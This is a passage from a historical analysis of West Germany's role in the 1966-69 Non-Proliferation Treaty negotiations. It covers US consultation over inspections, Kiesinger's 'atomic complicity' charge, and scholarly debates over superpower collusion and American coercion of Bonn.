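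On 31 March Washington offered a compromise in which the IAEA would verify Euratom's inspections instead of replacing them. But if the two organisations could not agree within three years on how to do this, IAEA inspection would apply automatically. American officials called this the "guillotine" clause. It would have weakened Euratom in the negotiations, because the IAEA could have waited for the deadline.

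Bonn suggested a substitute on 19 April that kept the three-year deadline but removed the automatic penalty. The United States accepted it in the NATO Council the next day. This was full consultation, since Washington replaced its own paragraph to meet a West German objection before presenting the text to Moscow. Foster gave the new version to Roshchin on 25 April, and Roshchin flatly rejected it.

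| Subject | Earlier American position | Change after allied objections | Result by August 1967 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection in Euratom countries | Direct IAEA inspection, later a compromise with a "guillotine" | IAEA verification of Euratom's work, without an automatic penalty | Moscow refuses; the article stays blank |
| Scope of inspection | All peaceful nuclear activities | Nuclear material only | Blank, as part of the same article |
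| Use of instruments | General support for research to reduce inspectors' access | Specific support for instruments at strategic points | Moscow accepts a paragraph on automation in the preamble |
| Peaceful nuclear work | A statement in the preamble | A right in the body of the treaty | A separate article, based on a Soviet draft |
| Amendments | A majority including all nuclear powers can bind every party | Amendments bind only the countries that accept them | Foster offers Moscow this or another formula |

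Other countries helped West Germany win some of these changes. Its Euratom partners also fought over inspections, and many non-nuclear countries wanted firmer protection for peaceful nuclear work. The footnotes in Malin's draft attribute only the replacement for the "guillotine" to Bonn by name.

Bonn had asked that every country with a nuclear reactor get a veto over amendments to the treaty. Washington refused, but borrowed a rule from the new treaty on outer space under which an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. In June Foster offered Roshchin a choice between this rule and one that would give a veto to all the nuclear powers and to parties on the IAEA's board. Washington also rejected a West German proposal that the treaty take effect only when a majority of the fifty countries with reactors had ratified it.

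The allies' objections also delayed the draft treaty. The superpowers had hoped to present a joint draft in February 1967. In March the Geneva committee adjourned because Washington said it needed to consult its allies further about inspections. In May the NATO Council let the United States present a partial draft, though the West Germans and Italians agreed only reluctantly. Moscow then took nearly two months to respond, apparently because of the Arab–Israeli war. On 24 August the superpowers presented separate but identical texts with the article on inspections left blank.

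Bonn's influence was greatest on this blank article. The next part of the agency's history, released by the U.S. Department of State, covers West German, Italian and Japanese objections to a Soviet compromise in September. It then lists letters between Brandt and Rusk, West German amendments and five Euratom principles, all of which preceded a new American proposal on 2 November. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson once joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". The joke had some basis on inspections, but the Germans had written nothing on who could own nuclear weapons.

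### The case for secrecy

Rusk had practical reasons to fear early disclosure. In 1964 Washington had privately asked its allies whether each would pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the project collapsed because West Germany and Italy objected. If in October 1966 Rusk had shown Bonn a text that banned joint ownership, Erhard's government could have rallied opposition in NATO and the US Congress before anyone knew whether Moscow would accept it. The newspaper report of 21 October also suggests that a text given to the whole Council might not have stayed secret for long.

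He could also fairly say that the talks did not commit the United States. Washington had already disowned one draft that Foster had accepted. When it let Foster present the next one in November, Rusk told Fisher, "This whole operation has to be renounceable by us if need be." Foster repeated to Roshchin that Washington could not finally agree to any wording until it had fully consulted its allies.

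Moscow does not seem to have taken this reservation very seriously. When Rusk told Gromyko in September that he would have to consult the allies before signing, the Soviet note-taker concluded that Washington expected little trouble winning their approval. The allies were free to object in December, but Rusk would have had to risk the agreement with Moscow to satisfy them. Neither article changed, which suggests that he was unwilling to take that risk.

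Rusk's main reason for waiting was that he wanted to avoid a quarrel until he was sure the Soviets were serious. Roshchin's complete draft of 17 November was strong evidence that they were, but Brandt did not see Article I for almost another month. The change of government in Bonn between late October and December may help explain the delay, because showing the text to a government about to fall would have been awkward. Neither Moser nor the agency's history gives this as a reason.

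Confiding in a few people in Bonn would have been less risky than a full debate in NATO. Rusk had apparently trusted the British foreign secretary with the text in October. The West Germans might have leaked it, and had a stronger motive to do so than the British because they stood to lose the most, but that also gave them the strongest claim to be heard. Erhard had told Johnson in September that nobody expected a jointly owned force any longer, so an outright refusal was less likely than in 1964.

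Secrecy probably made it easier to agree on Article I. The dispute over inspections shows how long the allies could argue once they had a text, and Moscow might have read a similar dispute in October as proof that Bonn still wanted the bomb. But Rusk's decision meant that Foster weighed the West German veto over nuclear use without consulting any West Germans.

Moser did not claim that Washington had consulted Bonn in October. He wrote that if Kiesinger had a case, it rested on Rusk's decision, and he advised his superiors to explain that decision on the grounds Rusk had given at the time. He complained that the United States was now "victimized" by its earlier record of supporting German interests. In February 1966 the president had written to the chancellor himself about a few amendments, more than five weeks before presenting them in Geneva. By contrast, in November, when a whole treaty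 was under discussion in New York, a second secretary at the embassy was told that there was no news.

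## Kiesinger's charge of atomic complicity

On 27 February 1967, Chancellor Kiesinger told an association of publishers and journalists from his own party, the CDU, that the United States was giving his government too little information about the treaty. The speech became known for his harsher description of the superpowers' dealings as *atomares Komplizentum*, or "atomic complicity".

### The speech

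The complaint about information has better support in the contemporary press than the phrase "atomic complicity". In *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), The Press printed an 84-word agency report that paraphrased the complaint and quoted one sentence in English: "I look upon our relations with the U.S. with great worry." The reporter evidently had even this at second hand, because he wrote only that Kiesinger "is reported to have told" the meeting so. The report does not contain the words "atomic complicity". The reporter could easily have left them out of such a short item, but their absence is a reason not to rely too heavily on Kiesinger's exact wording.

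American officials also focused on the complaint about information. Moser's draft reply of 1 March did not address the idea that the superpowers were accomplices.

The German word is stronger than its usual translation, "complicity", which can mean little more than going along with something. A *Komplize* is an accomplice, normally in a crime. Kiesinger was therefore accusing the United States, his country's protector, of helping the Soviet Union, its main adversary, to commit a wrong against West Germany.

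More information would not have answered that accusation, because Washington could explain itself promptly to Bonn and still be Moscow's accomplice. By late February Washington was already telling Bonn a good deal. On 22 February, five days before the speech, Ambassador McGhee called on Kiesinger and left him the draft preamble and a summary of how Washington interpreted the treaty. Kiesinger's complaint was fairer as a description of the previous autumn.

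### What Kiesinger wanted

One can only infer Kiesinger's motives, but his position at home may help explain the speech. Twelve days earlier, Strauss had written to him about a treaty "imposed on us". Other conservatives went further in public. According to Schrafstetter, critics in the CDU and CSU called the treaty "a Versailles of cosmic dimension" and "worse than the Morgenthau plan", a wartime American proposal to turn Germany into a farming country. But Brandt's Social Democrats wanted to sign on suitable terms, and Kiesinger needed both camps to keep his government together. By attacking how the superpowers had made the treaty, he could show his party that he was defending German interests without committing himself to rejecting the treaty.

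Kiesinger also had to think about voters further to the right. The National Democratic Party (NPD), an ultra-nationalist party that opposed the treaty, had a series of election successes between 1966 and 1968. The CDU and CSU feared they would lose "a significant number of votes" to it if West Germany signed before the 1969 election. Kiesinger used the NPD in his diplomacy as well, raising it with John McCloy and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson. Wilson replied that the party reminded him of the Welsh Nationalists, and made clear he still wanted West Germany to sign.

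Kiesinger had reason to hope that another protest would produce more assurances, because public indignation had produced them in 1963. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Chancellor Adenauer strongly opposed it. His government complained that its allies had not consulted it and that East Germany could sign too, which seemed to undermine Bonn's claim to speak for all Germans. Bonn signed only after weeks of allied consultation, and after Washington and London had formally declared that the treaty did not imply recognition of East Germany.

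Kiesinger does not seem to have wanted a break with the United States. In April he told the American vice president, Hubert Humphrey, that he was "not against the treaty as such", according to a secret telegram from the US Embassy in Bonn (1967). He does not seem to have wanted France as a new protector either. Türk (2006), in *Die Europapolitik der Großen Koalition 1966-1969*, reports the historian Dirk Kroegel's conclusion that Kiesinger let Adenauer believe he would build a political union with de Gaulle, but evaded the French president's offers so that West Germany would not become dependent on France.

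Schrafstetter argues that the nationalist rhetoric also weakened Bonn's case on points where many other countries shared its concerns, such as civil nuclear research and the treaty's duration. Critics at home reminded the government that a country with two world wars on its conscience was badly placed to lead opposition to the treaty. The journalist Reinhard Appel urged the government to accept that Germany's past made it a special case, and to work for a fairer treaty instead of standing aside. The rhetoric became milder after hostile reactions abroad.

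### The argument behind the phrase

Kiesinger's charge was political rhetoric, but it rests on an argument that one can set out and test:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union share an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.
2. They act on that interest together.
3. The cost of their action falls on their allies.
4. The allies have not agreed to bear it.

There is little doubt about the shared interest, and some Western leaders admitted privately that it concerned Germany in particular. In 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Kennedy that fear of Germany was one of the few genuine emotions the Soviet leaders allowed themselves, and that "this is one subject on which our interests coincide with that of the Russians". He thought no American or British government could look calmly on a Germany with nuclear weapons. According to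 Schrafstetter, Macmillan wanted the test ban mainly to prevent Germany from acquiring them.

But American and Soviet interests only partly overlapped. Moscow opposed any West German share in nuclear weapons, while Washington had for years favoured a joint force. Their positions converged only when Washington gave up on that force, so their common interest was narrower and more recent than the charge of complicity suggests.

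The superpowers plainly acted together on Articles I and II, which American and Soviet negotiators drafted while Bonn waited. Soviet behaviour made this look worse. At a press conference in London, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said that West Germany should sign "whether she wants this or not", in a translation circulated by the US Department of State (1967). Schrafstetter attributes a similar remark to Foreign Minister Gromyko and writes that his British hosts did not dispute it. American officials did not talk to Bonn like this, but a West German listener could easily have concluded that the Soviets were saying aloud what the Western powers thought. The superpowers hardly acted as partners on inspections, though, since American negotiators spent much of 1967 defending the allies' wishes against Soviet objections.

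West Germany's losses are harder to measure. Its promise of 1954 had already limited its choices, so it lost less than a country with a free choice would have. It did lose options, accept unequal inspections and take on a new obligation to Moscow, but this harm was much smaller than the ruin that talk of the Morgenthau plan implied. Countries that were not allies faced such burdens too, as Brazil's objections showed. The nuclear powers promised not to hand weapons to anyone, but Washington gave up little by this once it had dropped the idea of a joint force.

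West Germany could legally stay out of the treaty and not be bound by it, as France did for many years, but in practice it had far less freedom than France. Whether Bonn consented therefore depends partly on what counts as consent. The New York Times wrote that if any government could not abstain, it was the West German one. A government analysis in Bonn warned that refusing to sign, combined with further gains for the NPD, could lead to "complete international isolation". Malin expected "tremendous" international pressure on the Germans once the treaty existed.

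A government can also consent to a treaty it had no chance to shape. Bonn had no visible influence on the wording of Articles I and II, but it had a good deal of influence on the American position on inspections. Kiesinger's argument is therefore strong for those two articles, which dealt with the weapons themselves, but weak for much of the rest of the treaty. It also describes December 1966 better than the following summer.

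### Complicity, collusion and condominium

If all four premises hold, the superpowers colluded, meaning that they cooperated as rivals for their joint gain and harmed a third party that had not agreed to the arrangement. Complicity is also a moral charge, so Kiesinger would have had to show that Washington wronged Bonn, most plausibly through a breach of loyalty. The Soviet Union owed West Germany no such loyalty. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and had long supported its wish for a share in a nuclear force, but then negotiated that share away without telling Bonn. That was a poor way to treat an ally, though it is less clear that Washington had ever owed Bonn a share in the force.

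A condominium, meaning standing joint rule by two powers over the affairs of others, would have been much worse than cooperation on one subject. During the treaty negotiations, Moscow claimed a right to intervene in West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which make exceptions for action against the enemy states of the Second World War. Had Washington endorsed this claim, or asked for a share in deciding when to use it, talk of joint rule over Germany would have been justified. The NPT let the superpowers object to a West German bomb but gave them no joint authority over West German foreign policy, and they continued to oppose each other over Berlin and the division of Germany.

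Collusion also differs from ordinary arms control between rivals, which an ally may welcome because it makes war less likely. One useful way to tell them apart is to ask who gives something up. Under the test ban, the superpowers gave up some of their own tests, while West Germany had no weapons to test. The NPT was more lopsided, because it required the other parties to renounce nuclear weapons altogether but required the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith about their own arsenals.

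Bonn's protest against the NPT cannot by itself prove that the superpowers colluded, because West German politicians had protested in much the same terms against the test ban, which required Bonn to give up little. They had compared that treaty to Versailles too, and Heinrich von Brentano, a former foreign minister, had lamented "American appeasement". Assessing the charge of collusion requires examining the NPT's terms and how the superpowers reached them.

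### The treaty as great-power collusion

Almost fifty years later, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) used collusion as an explanation of the NPT rather than an accusation. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* presents a game-theoretic model, which works out what each government will do given what it expects the others to do. They meant to combine two popular accounts of the treaty that they considered incomplete. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries join willingly because they benefit. In the other, it is a cartel through which the nuclear powers keep the weapons for themselves, much as Strauss had described it.

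In their model, most countries would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one where every country has the bomb, and they will do without it if others do the same. A few countries want nuclear weapons whatever the others do. If they succeed, their neighbours no longer have a good reason to hold back, and the bargain fails. Somebody has to stop these countries, and only the superpowers are strong enough. But coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers will do it only if there are few countries to coerce.

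Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries could build nuclear weapons. Seven would abstain if the others did, and three want the weapons regardless. Each superpower has the resources to restrain two countries.

| Situation | Countries to restrain | Countries the superpowers can restrain | Countries that build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bargain and no coercion | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both superpowers coerce, without a bargain | 10 | 4 | 6 |
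| A bargain, but only one superpower coerces | 3 | 2 | At least 1, and perhaps its neighbours |
| A bargain, and both superpowers coerce | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The superpowers must therefore collude, both to share the burden and to assure each other that neither will exploit the other's efforts. If Washington alone had pressed its allies to give up nuclear weapons, for example, it would have borne all the resentment, while Moscow got a non-nuclear West Germany without any effort. Moscow might even have tried to win over the offended ally. A joint treaty reduces this danger because each superpower commits itself to restraining its own side.

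Coe and Vaynman also explain why the superpowers began to cooperate when they did. The United States had watched France become harder to manage as it acquired nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had the same experience with China. Both superpowers came to see proliferation as a threat to their control over their alliances, which made them more willing to make sacrifices to prevent it. Coe and Vaynman support this argument with documents on the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and test its predictions on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke its rules. Their theory implies that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to what earlier studies had found.

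Kiesinger's speech presented West Germany as the victim of a deal between its protector and its adversary. The model is in one way bleaker for an ally, because the protector has its own reason to want the ally non-nuclear. A nuclear-armed ally could risk disobeying it, so the ally's loss of independence is part of the protector's aim. But most allies in the model also have a reason to welcome collusion. A country willing to forgo nuclear weapons needs someone to restrain its less willing neighbours, and two superpowers can do this more reliably than one.

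It is not clear whether West Germany was a willing participant or a spoiler. Its leaders repeatedly denied wanting a national nuclear arsenal, and Krieger doubts that they ever sought one, which suggests it was not a spoiler. But it wanted a share in an allied nuclear force and resisted the treaty for years, so it was hardly an eager participant. Perhaps it was willing to comply in return for concessions, in which case Washington had good reason to offer them before considering coercion. A model that sorts countries into willing participants and spoilers is little help in predicting how such a bargain would go.

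In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of responses to recent work on proliferation, the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts the model's claim that trouble with France and China was the main cause. He argues that Moscow's chief concern had been Germany all along, and that its growing quarrel with China only made it more anxious to stabilise Europe.

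On the American side, Nuti emphasises the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. While America was safe from attack, it could station missiles in Europe and let allies have some control over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally with access to nuclear weapons might draw the United States into a war that would destroy it. Preventing war became more important than satisfying the allies. A US congressional committee had already found in 1960 that American control over some weapons at bases in Europe was dangerously weak.

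Nuti's explanation fits the West German case better in some respects. It accounts for the Soviet preoccupation with Bonn, which Macmillan had noticed before the break between Moscow and Peking was complete. It also suggests that Washington retreated from the joint force in response to danger, and that the effect on alliance discipline was a secondary benefit. But it would have given Kiesinger little comfort, because if the superpowers were accepting the existing order in Europe, they were also accepting the division of Germany.

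Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, found the model convincing but noted that Coe and Vaynman had designed it for a world of two superpowers. She asked whether a rising power such as China would share the Soviet interest in collusion, and whether the United States would continue to bear the burden of enforcement alone. Citing American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, she added that Washington still seemed to treat strategically valuable partners more gently. West Germany was more valuable to the United States than any of these. Superpowers may therefore collude without taking harsh measures against an ally that one of them badly needs.

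### What Bonn gained

The best reply to Kiesinger is that the superpowers did cooperate, but West Germany did not lose by it. In 1954 Bonn had promised not to produce nuclear weapons, while its neighbours made no comparable promise. The NPT required the same of every non-nuclear country that joined, including those in Eastern Europe, and so turned a special restriction on Germany into a general rule. Hal Brands, reviewing Coe and Vaynman, singled out this kind of reassurance as crucial. A government can more easily do without nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to keep its peers from getting them.

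Macmillan had used a version of this argument before the treaty existed. He told Kennedy that the Germans could renounce nuclear weapons without losing face if many other countries did so too, and that a later nationalist leader could then no longer present the terms of 1954 as "another Versailles". The idea was sensible, but Macmillan misjudged how it would sound in Bonn, where members of the government were soon calling the test ban a Versailles as well. State Department officials later wondered whether West Germany might recover some moral standing by leading other countries in renouncing nuclear weapons. According to Schrafstetter, nobody in West Germany seriously discussed this idea.

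West Germans had good reasons for this lack of enthusiasm. They compared themselves mainly with Britain and France, and the treaty let both countries keep their nuclear weapons. It also did nothing to reduce the Soviet arsenal. The neighbours it bound were mostly allies of West Germany or of the Soviet Union, and Moscow had little wish to see a Polish or East German bomb. Malin reported to his superiors in April 1967 that the Germans saw little benefit to themselves in the treaty. They may have underrated their long-term gain, especially if several other European countries would otherwise have gone nuclear. But that gain would have been hard for a chancellor to show his party, because it consisted of something not happening.

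This reply also does not answer part of Kiesinger's complaint. An ally has reason to object when others decide on its behalf that a deal benefits it, even if they are right. The benefits weaken the claim that the superpowers sacrificed West Germany, but they do not justify leaving it out of the decision. If Bonn stood to gain, Washington could have made that case to it in October 1966 and listened to the answer.

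### Humphrey and Johnson in Germany

The Americans responded to the speech mostly with reassurance. Foster visited in March, and Vice President Humphrey came to Bonn in early April after raising the treaty in the Netherlands, Italy, Britain and Geneva. He told Kiesinger that President Johnson gave the treaty high priority.

Kiesinger called the treaty the "single most difficult problem" between the two countries. The German position might seem paradoxical, he said, because Bonn had renounced nuclear weapons and did not want national control of them. But he wanted a united Europe to be able to have a modern defence, and said other European countries did too. He understood and respected France's wish that Germany should not control nuclear arms. He also distanced himself from the reactions in the German press. Some people thought the treaty politically unacceptable, he said, but he and most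 of his ministers did not.

Kiesinger now described the Soviet Union as the main political difficulty. West Germany, he said, would be taking on an obligation to a country that had attacked, slandered and threatened it for years without any reason. He said his government was honestly trying to improve relations, and the Soviet Union had responded with a note accusing it of nuclear plotting and of wanting to reverse the results of the war. He cited Kosygin's remark in London, and also objected that the Soviet Union would take part, directly or indirectly, in supervising the inspections.

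This was a noticeable change of emphasis from Kiesinger's February speech, which had criticized Washington. He may have been being polite to an American guest. The two complaints are compatible, however, because superpower cooperation would have troubled Bonn much less if Moscow had been friendly. Kiesinger was also giving Humphrey a chance to show that the United States was on Germany's side.

Humphrey spoke of the Soviets more harshly than a partner in a condominium normally would. He called the Soviet note impolite and arrogant, and suggested that Moscow wrote such things partly to reassure Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader. He said Washington would have to speak to the Soviets about it. He even suspected Moscow of using inspections to cause trouble in the Western alliance. The Soviets had at first wanted no inspections at all, and had apparently changed their minds when they saw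 how much the subject divided the allies.

He also suggested that, since the Soviets might not like American inspectors in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, the two sides could perhaps work out a reciprocal arrangement or use inspectors from non-aligned countries, as the United Nations did in its peacekeeping missions. He promised full American cooperation on civil technology and offered to put it in an agreement. He said that a united Europe should have some right to inherit the British and French nuclear forces, and that the point "must be clearly tied down". Kiesinger answered that he did not know what the Soviet Union would say about that.

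Humphrey's sympathy had limits. He treated inspections as the crux of the debate and thought that if West Germany could settle this point, all the others would be settled too. Kiesinger had just told him that the main problem was political and concerned Moscow. Better inspection rules could protect German industry, but West Germany would still have an obligation to the Soviet Union under any treaty that both countries joined.

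Later that month, Johnson came to Germany for Adenauer's funeral and had what the National Security Archive describes as an "extended discussion" of the treaty with Kiesinger. Malin had written in his briefing paper for the trip that the latest changes to the draft should go far to meet German objections to the wording, provided that Moscow accepted them. Kiesinger would then have to decide whether German interests could be reconciled with "the very concept of the Treaty". He faced a critical press and a core of determined opponents in his own party, government and parliament.

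The visits eased the tone of the dispute without settling it, and Kiesinger never approved the treaty.

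## Whether American pressure brought West Germany into the treaty

Kiesinger left office in October 1969 without signing the NPT, and Brandt's new government signed it within six weeks. American officials had been urging Bonn to join for three years while also quarrelling with it over troops and money, so Bonn could seem to have given in to American pressure. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that American guarantees alone could not restrain West Germany and that Washington also had to threaten it with military abandonment. But Bonn signed nearly ten months after President Richard Nixon had forbidden his officials to press it to do so.

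### Four tests

Coercion is leverage that works through a threat. To credit it with the West German signature, one would have to find four things:

1. Washington demanded that Bonn sign.
2. Bonn was told, or could work out, what it would lose by refusing.
3. West German leaders believed that refusing would bring the loss and signing would prevent it.
4. Bonn then changed course because of the threat, and would not have done so otherwise.

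| Instrument | Demand | Penalty | Belief | Change of course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | Sign the treaty | None clearly tied to signing; Walt Rostow's warning of February 1968 comes closest | Bonn feared withdrawals, but expected some whatever it did | No signature for another 21 months |
| Offset payments | Pay for the troops | Proportional troop cuts | Bonn took the threat seriously | Some money and a promise on gold, nothing on the treaty |
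| Security assurances | Sign the treaty | None that demonstrably reached Bonn | Bonn doubted that the guarantee would last, with or without a threat | Milder objections in 1967 |
| Nuclear fuel | Sign the treaty, by rumour | Loss of enriched uranium, by rumour | Strauss was unsure | Strauss opposed the treaty more fiercely |

The offset dispute comes closest to meeting all four tests, but there Washington was demanding money. Bonn paid late and only in part, even though the demand was clear and it knew the penalty. McNamara's threat evidently had limited effect on a government that had to balance its budget, and signing the treaty was a much larger demand because it might split the cabinet.

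The evidence on troops is harder to judge. American officials demanded that West Germany sign the treaty, and West Germans feared that American troops would be withdrawn, but there is no clear connection between the demand and the fear. Gerzhoy's case depends on whether Rostow linked the two in 1968.

### The case for coercion

Miller (2016) reports in *Article Review 50* that, by Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, although many alliance theorists assume that a country with a nuclear protector does not need its own bomb. The 12 included South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, which all had large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons on their soil.

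Gerzhoy argues that an exposed ally may trust the present American president and still doubt that a later one will risk American cities to defend it. Having its own bomb would insure the ally against that risk. Better guarantees cannot remove the doubt, because the next president could withdraw those too. The protector therefore has to make its protection conditional, by threatening to leave if the ally pursues nuclear weapons and promising to stay if it gives them up.

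Both the threat and the promise are necessary. Without the threat, the ally can enjoy American protection and still keep its nuclear option, but if it hears only the threat, it may conclude that the Americans will leave anyway and that it should start building nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy expects the combination to work when the ally depends heavily on its protector for defence. He made the same point in an article on Saudi Arabia, which could not replace American military help, and concluded that Washington could contain Saudi opposition to a nuclear deal with Iran by combining reassurance with coercion.

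Miller thinks this theory explains West Germany better than a rival account by the political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs. They expect an ally to see little benefit in nuclear weapons if its protector shares all its serious threats and is strong enough to deal with them. Washington and Bonn shared the Soviet threat, and the American commitment to West Germany was perhaps the strongest the United States had ever made. By their account, Bonn should have had no interest in nuclear weapons.

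The West German case runs from 1954 to 1969. According to Miller, in Gerzhoy's account Johnson gave up the MLF in the mid-1960s, which weakened the American assurances, and Bonn began to show interest in nuclear weapons again. Gerzhoy sees heavy American pressure behind Kiesinger's change of tone during 1967, when he went from attacking the treaty in public to promising in private that West Germany would not block it.

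Gerzhoy's most important document records a meeting in February 1968 between Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led the CDU/CSU members of parliament and came as Kiesinger's envoy. Rostow told Barzel that Germany had to depend on collective security. If it refused to sign and chose to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and enter a dangerous period in which it "might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy believes that West German leaders could not have resisted the pressure to sign after this.

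These were harsh words to an ally, and Barzel could reasonably have taken them as a threat, since the alliance that would break up protected his country. But Rostow was describing a West Germany that both refused the treaty and built a bomb, and Bonn was considering only the refusal. A West German government that stayed out of the treaty but did not build a bomb could have told itself that his warning did not apply.

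Barzel also left the warning out of his memorandum summarising the conversation for Kiesinger. Instead, he described how he had presented Bonn's wishes on the treaty. He may have mentioned the warning to the chancellor in person, but an envoy who thought he had received an ultimatum would normally have put it in writing. When the treaty opened for signature five months later, Bonn declined to sign.

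Kiesinger's change of tone cannot have been a response to Rostow, because it came earlier. Other pressure might explain it, but Washington had also given Bonn written interpretations and changes to the draft in the meantime, and Kiesinger may have shouted in February 1967 partly to get them. *Correspondence* (Schneider and Gerzhoy 2016) debates the American role. Elsewhere in this debate, Jonas Schneider has pointed out that the Johnson administration chose patient persuasion over ruthless methods.

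The record of a talk between Rusk and Strauss on 23 July 1968 is also used as evidence of coercion. According to *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (Goroku 2018), it shows the Americans warning that further delay would provoke Western as well as Eastern countries. This was pressure, but the penalty it threatened was other countries' displeasure. Goroku thinks the Johnson administration combined coercion with reassurance. In September, for example, the United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the Soviet claim to a right of intervention in West Germany and said that NATO would respond at once to an attack.

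### Troops as reassurance

Other scholars reverse Gerzhoy's emphasis, arguing that American coercion did less to restrain West Germany than many accounts assume, and that American soldiers stationed there did more. They say the soldiers made the nuclear guarantee believable because they would be in any war from the first day.

The best evidence comes from 1956, long before the treaty. On 13 July the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated and President Eisenhower had no intention of pulling divisions out of Europe, but Adenauer was appalled. He warned Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he wrote in a letter that American troops would leave Germany, and even all of Europe, within four years.

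In October 1956 Adenauer moved Strauss from minister for atomic affairs to minister of defence. By December 1957 Bonn had quietly begun work with France and Italy on jointly producing nuclear weapons. A growing Soviet threat does not explain the timing of these moves very well, because relations with Moscow had been improving in these years and the two governments had restored diplomatic ties in 1955. Adenauer also cared about West Germany's rank beside Britain and France, but this had not changed suddenly in the summer of 1956.

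De Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after returning to power. American officials had known that the three governments were working on something but were unsure how far it involved nuclear weapons. A French decision, rather than an American threat, ended the closest West Germany came to a share in producing a bomb.

When Kennedy asked Adenauer in 1961 about his promise of 1954, Adenauer said that he stood by it, but that it was legally valid only while circumstances remained unchanged. He claimed that Dulles had accepted this principle, but the State Department could not confirm this in a study the following year. An American withdrawal would clearly have changed those circumstances.

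All this suggests that a threat to remove the troops might have backfired, because Adenauer had looked for other weapons when he thought the troops were leaving. Gerzhoy's theory allows for this. In 1956 Adenauer heard a rumour of cuts that he could not prevent, and he had no promise that the soldiers would stay if he behaved well. A conditional threat might have worked differently, but Washington never made the condition clear in the 1960s.

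Miller, who is much more favourable to Gerzhoy, raises a related difficulty by asking how much reassurance an ally needs before coercion will work. Gerzhoy first stresses troops and consultation on strategy, but his own account of the MLF suggests that Bonn also wanted a share in controlling the weapons. If so, Washington gave up one of its main assurances when it agreed with Moscow on Article I.

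Miller also asks why an ally would start a nuclear programme if it could foresee American coercion. He suggests that Bonn may not have expected harsh treatment, because the United States had no firm reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. This helps to explain West German behaviour in the 1950s, but it makes the silence about threats in the later records a bigger problem for Gerzhoy's argument. Without such a reputation, the United States could not have left its threats unspoken and would have had to state them to the person who made the decision.

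### When a costly threat works

A short calculation shows why a protector may have trouble coercing an ally whose defence it also needs. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for West Germany.

Suppose that an ally's government would lose 10 points by signing a treaty, mainly through trouble at home, and 50 points if its protector withdrew all its troops. The protector would lose 32 points by withdrawing them, so it will carry out its threat to do so only if it gains more than 32 in return, perhaps because other reluctant countries become frightened and sign. The ally does not know the size of this gain but considers any value between 0 and 40 equally likely, so it sees a chance of 8 in 40, or 20 per cent, that the protector will carry out the threat.

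The ally also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the troops will leave for other reasons even if it signs. Its refusal makes a difference only in the remaining 90 per cent of cases. Refusing therefore raises the risk of a withdrawal by 18 percentage points (20 per cent of 90) and the expected loss from withdrawal by 9 points (18 per cent of 50). The ally would lose 10 points by signing, so it refuses.

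| | Full withdrawal | Full withdrawal, cheaper for the protector | Full withdrawal, more dependent ally | Withdrawal of two brigades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ally's loss if the troops go | 50 | 50 | 60 | 15 |
| Protector's own cost | 32 | 28 | 32 | 8 |
| Chance that it punishes a refusal | 20% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the troops leave anyway | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Added risk from refusing | 18 points | 27 points | 18 points | 32 points |
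| Expected loss from refusing | 9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Ally's choice if signing costs 10 | Refuse | Sign | Sign | Refuse |

A modest fall in the protector's own loss, from 32 to 28, or a modest rise in the ally's dependence is enough to change the ally's choice. The strongest point in Gerzhoy's favour is that a country facing destruction without its protector may give way to a threat it thinks will probably never be carried out. Bonn's loss from a complete withdrawal could have been enormous.

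The threat to remove two brigades fails for a different reason. The ally finds the threat quite believable, but expects to lose the brigades in most cases whether or not it signs. If the protector could lower the chance of withdrawal after signing from 60 to 10 per cent, refusing would add 72 points to the risk, the expected loss from refusing would rise to 10.8, and the ally would sign. Gerzhoy is therefore right that a threat to withdraw troops can work better when the protector also promises to keep them there if the ally complies. Washington could not easily make this promise in 1967 because the Senate and the Pentagon both wanted to bring troops home.

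The drawbacks of signing matter just as much, and they depend on who governs the ally. For Kiesinger they included the possible break-up of his coalition. A chancellor who wanted the treaty for his own foreign policy, and whose coalition partners supported it, might see signing as a gain, in which case the United States would not need to threaten him.

### Nixon's order

Johnson had hoped to put more pressure on Bonn once the United States had ratified the treaty. On 20 August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and in October the Senate postponed its vote. According to Goroku, Johnson considered recalling the Senate for a special session as late as 25 November, but the leaders of both parties were unreceptive. The delay made it hard for him to press West Germany to sign a treaty that his own Senate had not approved. The treaty's opponents in Bonn grew more confident,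 and the invasion made even leading Social Democrats wary of signing soon.

Nixon cared much less about the treaty than Johnson had. He told his National Security Council on 29 January 1969 that people overrated treaties, since a country that wanted nuclear weapons could break its word. He still decided to go ahead with ratification because abandoning the treaty would have damaged the arms talks he wanted with Moscow.

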